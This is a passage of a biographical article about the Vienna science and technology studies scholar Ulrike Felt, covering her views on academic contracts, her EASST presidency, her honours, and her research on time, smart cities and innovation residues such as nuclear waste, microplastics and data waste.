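Felt made her sharpest public criticism in the 2022 podcast, about contracts. She spoke of the many people who spend years in insecure posts hoping to get into the system, and drew on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote about the power of those who can make others wait. This power depends on leaving people some hope, so that they remain willing to wait.

Felt did not want to return to the time when universities, in her view, gave too many people permanent posts too early and so shut out whole generations after them. After that, for a long time, young researchers could get almost nothing that lasted longer than four or six years. Tenure-track posts, which become permanent if the holder meets agreed targets, were a first step towards a middle way. But Felt, who sat on an advisory board at the Technical University of Munich, thought Munich handled them better.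 A tenure-track professor there got resources and could negotiate a salary. Vienna offered a reduced version of a professorship, so colleagues with similar achievements had unequal conditions, which she considered bad for an institution.

Her main target was the eight-year legal limit on the total time someone can spend on fixed-term contracts at the same university. Parliament had given the rule its current form in a 2021 amendment to the Universities Act. Its supporters wanted to push universities to offer permanent posts instead of one short contract after another. Felt saw that when a university has no permanent post to offer, it trains very able people, some of whom also gain experience abroad, and then has to tell them that they are excellent but their eight years are up. She said she had never seen such a rule anywhere else, except perhaps in Germany, which she did not regard as a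 model. She had watched many good people leave for countries that offered secure jobs earlier.

Under the present law, Felt herself would have reached the limit on fixed-term employment before her habilitation if all nine of her years at Vienna up to then had been fixed-term.

Felt proposed instead that universities give people lasting posts but be allowed to dismiss those who stop performing, as other employers can. She also wanted them to assess performance more fully, counting supervision and the courage to try something new as well as papers. The two proposals depend on each other, and the second is harder. If universities still judge people by simple indicators, as she complained they did, easier dismissal would make researchers with slow or risky projects less secure than before. It would also give department heads and deans new power over their staff, and Felt had been both. But the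 existing rule removes good and bad researchers alike, and she was right that a university gains nothing from that.

She was just as critical of the idea that leaving academia is a failure. Social science departments can accept far more doctoral students than a laboratory with a fixed number of benches, and many of these students fund themselves. Telling them all that a doctorate is the first step in an academic career is misleading, because there are so few posts afterwards. Some of her own former doctoral students had gone into research funding agencies, science communication or project management, and were happy there. Felt also objected to the expectation that every academic must spend time abroad. She thought time abroad opened people's minds, but that not everyone can move at the moment when a career is supposed to require it.

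## EASST presidency, honours and present research, 2014 to 2026

In December 2016, while Felt was still dean, the members of her field's learned society, the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST), elected her president. EASST held its first conference in Austria, in a castle near Graz, in 1981. There Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist who had almost finished his doctorate, met Wiebe Bijker over dinner. Bijker and Karin Bijsterveld recall in the EASST Review (2022) that Pinch had accepted a research post in the Netherlands by the time the drinking ended. Pinch and Bijker then wrote the paper that launched the "social construction of technology", one of the best-known approaches in STS.

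Many STS scholars work in departments of engineering, medicine or sociology, where few colleagues share their interests, so they depend on such meetings. EASST's Council organises the conferences, nominates candidates for awards and supports students and local events. It also oversees the journal *Science & Technology Studies* and the *EASST Review*, and represents members in European research politics. The Council meets at least twice a year and in 2020 had thirteen seats, including the president's (EASST, 2020). Felt organised and chaired Council meetings, but the Council as a whole governed the association and set its priorities. A president's influence therefore depends largely on finding money and persuading people.

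Felt had sat on the Council from 1994 to 1999. In 2000 she chaired the organising and programme committees of a joint EASST and 4S conference in Vienna. She was already raising money and reserving rooms when Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party entered the Austrian government that February. Other scientific societies began to cancel meetings in the country, and some members of EASST and 4S wanted to do the same.

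Rob Hagendijk, then president of EASST, remembers that Felt was shocked and torn. She consulted him and Sheila Jasanoff, the president of 4S, and they decided to ask the members of both societies. If enough of them agreed, the conference would go ahead and openly support Austria's democratic forces. Martina Erlemann, who helped to organise the conference as a doctoral student, recalls Felt's argument that Vienna was now more than ever the right place, because people could use STS to examine how technology and politics affect each other. A boycott would also have isolated the Austrian scholars who opposed the government.

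### President, 2017 to 2021

Felt was president of EASST from 2017 until the end of 2021. Her Academia Europaea entry gives 2020 as the end of her term, probably because that was EASST's original plan. Council posts lasted four years, and the EASST Review (2017) introduced her as president for 2017 to 2020. EASST advertised the presidency as vacant from January 2021, but Maja Horst, who won the election, first spent a year as president elect. Felt chaired her last Council meeting in December 2021, and the Council's message of thanks gives her dates as 2017 to 2021.

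Her first conference as president was in Lancaster, England, from 25 to 28 July 2018. EASST's programme also lists her on the programme committee. The next conference, a joint meeting with 4S in Prague in August 2020, moved online because of Covid-19, and the Czech organisers transferred 435 sessions and 1,777 presentations.

Sally Wyatt, a former EASST president, thought this was the right decision, but wrote in the EASST Review (2020) that her heart sank at the news. She did not manage all four days. Other work distracted her, and seeing her friends in little rectangles on a screen frustrated her. She preferred a panel on computer hackers, for which the organisers had interviewed the speakers and released the conversations as nine podcasts.

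The Council credited Felt with making the association more professional. Ignacio Farías, who edited the *EASST Review* until 2020, thanked her for securing its funding and for keeping EASST a place of intellectual friendship. He recalled that someone once broke into the president's email account and sent Council members urgent requests for money, and that the account took ages to restore. EASST called a special general meeting during the months of the election. It now has a code of ethics and house rules for its Council, although these may not date from Felt's presidency. The tributes are farewell messages from friends, so none lists what went wrong. Mike Michael of the University of Exeter came closest to criticism, with a joke about the "pithy and pitiless" questions she asked speakers at conferences.

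Horst, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, had stood at Felt's suggestion and had no opponent. In the EASST Review (2021), Horst proposed discussing an annual conference, partly so that European scholars could travel by train to meet instead of flying to other continents. She also wanted closer links with national associations. Alan Irwin of Copenhagen Business School mentioned a more basic doubt about whether a global field still needs a European society. He thought Felt's career showed that it did, because she noticed differences within Europe as well as what Europeans had in common. Felt was studying a similar question at the time in her work with Kamiel Mobach on CERN.

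### The politics of time

Felt gave one of the two opening lectures at the 2020 conference, whose theme was "Locating and Timing Matters". She spoke about time as a form of power. She argued that exclusion now happens tacitly, when people can't keep to the same timetable as everyone else, and no longer through institutions denying them resources or keeping them out of particular places. She saw the real expression of power in the divide between "those who can make time and those who are out of time".

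Andrea Núñez Casal, an early-career researcher, quoted the lecture in the *EASST Review* because it described her own situation. She had a child during her doctorate in Britain, where she had no support network, and could work only in short stretches between childcare, teaching and grant applications. She missed deadlines and conferences, and disappointed colleagues who had supported her. In March 2020 she caught Covid-19 and was ill for months.

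Núñez Casal's account supports Felt's point about timetables, but also suggests that Felt went too far in saying material resources no longer mattered. Núñez Casal describes British childcare as the most expensive in the world, and more money would have bought her some of the time she lacked.

Felt's 2022 chapter "Making and taking time" considers time in research that crosses disciplines. A team of hydrologists, sociologists and farmers, for example, may need a year to agree on a question. If the funder gives them three years and counts their papers at the end, they will look slower than a team from a single discipline that began with an agreed problem. According to her Falling Walls profile, Felt was finishing a book on the politics of time in academic research. *Academic Times* followed in 2025.

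### The *Handbook* and the honours

Felt was managing editor of the fourth edition of the *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies*, which MIT Press published in 2017. She edited it with Rayvon Fouché, Clark Miller and Laurel Smith-Doerr. Jasanoff, Pinch and two colleagues had edited the first edition in 1995. The field had changed so much since then that the 2017 editors commissioned all new chapters instead of revising old ones. Such a book matters more in STS than it would in physics, where textbooks largely cover the same required material. Newcomers to STS may take the handbook's table of contents as a map of the whole field and overlook subjects that have no chapter.

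4S gave Felt its Infrastructure Award in the same year. The timing suggests that the award was for the handbook, a shared resource that many scholars use, but it may also have recognised her five years running the society's journal.

EASST gave Felt and her co-authors its Ziman Award in 2014, before she became its president. The award recognises innovative cooperation in promoting public understanding of the social dimensions of science. They received it for a policy briefing on the future of science in society, written for the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations. The award commemorates John Ziman, a theoretical physicist who, like Felt, turned to the study of science, and who had reviewed Felt and Nowotny's book in *Nature*.

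In 2019 Academia Europaea, whose members elect new members for their scholarship, elected Felt to its section on social change and social thought. In 2024 the City of Vienna gave her its award for outstanding achievements in the social sciences. 4S awarded her the 2026 Bernal Prize for distinguished contributions to the field.

### Smart City Vienna

In 2021 Felt carried out a short study for Vienna's city administration on where people in the city come across science outside schools and universities. In the 2022 University of Vienna podcast, she said that many traditional institutions for communicating science were in or near districts with better-educated and wealthier residents. She considered it an important political task to reach people who would not come of their own accord.

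Her work with Pouya Sepehr on Vienna's "smart city" policy uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future achieved through science and technology. An engineer's dream of a city without traffic jams becomes an imaginary only when officials, companies and residents share it and institutions begin to plan and spend money accordingly.

Sepehr and Felt (2023), in *Urban Imaginaries as Tacit Governing Devices*, treat such visions as a means of governing. A shared picture of the future can steer people without an explicit order, alongside a city's laws and budgets. For example, if planners imagine a typical resident as someone who reports a broken street lamp through an app, they will design public participation for that person. A resident without a smartphone will then have less influence, although nobody decided to exclude anyone.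 Felt and Sepehr wrote about Vienna again in a 2024 article on how participation in the smart city works between policy and practice.

Felt had used the word "tacit" similarly in the 2020 lecture and in her 2012 chapter with Fochler. But tacit influence is harder to demonstrate than a law. Officials may borrow the language of the smart city to justify projects they wanted anyway. To show that an imaginary governs, a researcher needs to find decisions that would have gone differently without it.

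### Innovation Residues

In 2022 Felt was a winner in the social sciences and humanities category of the Falling Walls Global Call, an international competition run from Berlin, for "Innovation in Reverse". She also won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds ambitious projects by established researchers. The grant pays for "Innovation Residues", her main research since 2023. Both titles refer to her approach of starting with what a new technology leaves behind and asking who looks after it, whereas studies of innovation usually follow the technology from the laboratory to its users.

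The project compares nuclear waste, microplastics and what Felt calls "data waste". She chose whole fields of innovation over single inventions, so the nuclear case includes medicine and industry as well as power stations. Her team studies several countries and different levels of politics, down to individual citizens. In each case Felt asks whether people think about the residues at all, and what "infrastructures" they build to take care of them. She uses the word broadly enough to include a French attempt to require microplastic filters in washing machines. She conceded that critics could call the measure too small to matter much, but thought it would also make people aware of the problem.

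In the podcast, Felt described nuclear waste as a kind of colonialism of the future. She said that nuclear power looks wonderful if one measures only its carbon dioxide emissions, but that it leaves waste that will occupy people for 100,000 years or more, so the present generation is using a future that belongs to others. She thinks most people can imagine the lives of their grandchildren but hardly anything beyond them. A supporter of nuclear power could answer that carbon dioxide also affects the climate for thousands of years, so a country that burns gas instead is using other people's future too. By Felt's reasoning, both sides must count what they leave to later generations, but this does not settle which choice is better.

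Felt also deals with the question in practice, as a member of the board that advises the Austrian government on the final disposal of radioactive waste. Even without Zwentendorf, Austria's hospitals, industry and research laboratories produce such waste, though most of it is much less dangerous than the spent reactor fuel to which the figure of 100,000 years applies. On the board, Felt can closely observe how officials deal with a residue, but she is also helping to shape policy in the field she studies.

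Microplastics are harder to contain because they are already everywhere. They come from clothing, car tyres and cigarette filters, so Felt considers it naive to expect bottle recycling to solve the problem. She had heard a radio report about a tiny self-repairing robot that could find microplastics in water. She saw it as a typical response, because it adds another technology without addressing the cause. She also doubted that it could work at the scale needed, since researchers find microplastics as far away as the Antarctic.

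Data waste is the least familiar of the three cases, and Felt was still developing the term in 2022. She thought societies were embracing digital technology as euphorically as they had once embraced plastics and nuclear power. She asked whether it made sense to keep every piece of data, and who should select and maintain what was worth keeping. She had first-hand knowledge of this work from recent European projects on electronic health records, intensive care and environmental sensors in the Arctic.

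As part of this argument, Felt called artificial intelligence very important in some areas but asked whether it should spread to everything, because training each system takes an enormous amount of energy. Using it takes more energy, and the phones and computers people need also consume resources. She said she supported digitalisation and that the question was how to do it, not whether. She similarly rejected a simple choice between banning plastics and allowing them, and wanted a better way to weigh benefits against responsibilities to later generations.

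She also said that the data industry already caused more carbon emissions than aviation, but that depends on what one counts. Data centres alone emitted far less than aircraft at the time, while estimates that include networks and everybody's devices come close to aviation or exceed it. The term "data waste" is also problematic, because unused files are easy to get rid of, unlike plutonium or plastic particles in the sea. Much of the lasting damage from computing comes from electricity use and hardware, whether or not anyone keeps the data. The comparison with nuclear waste therefore works better for emissions and discarded equipment than for data.

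Felt's call for weighing also leaves open who should do it and by what measure, since the people most affected do not exist yet. But she said in the podcast that she was wary of announcing how things must be done and hoped to contribute by asking the right question.

### Autumn 2026

Felt is still a professor in the Vienna department. The University of Vienna's biography also lists her on the management board of its Environment and Climate Hub and as a member of two research platforms, one on plastics and one on the governance of digital practices.

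In the winter semester of 2026 she is teaching the lecture course on the key questions and concepts of STS and its discussion class, according to the University of Vienna's course directory. She also teaches "Coping with trouble I", a seminar for master's students writing their theses, and a research colloquium for doctoral candidates. Another seminar, "Problematic Legacies", covers the subject of her ERC project and connects innovation residues with environmental justice.

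The department chose "What is STS and where is it going?" as the topic of its first Semester Talk, on 3 November 2026. The University of Vienna's *STS Vienna Semester Talk* announced an informal panel chaired by Fochler, with Felt, Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Michela Cozza of the University of Trento as guests. Cozza had joined the EASST Council in Felt's last year as president.
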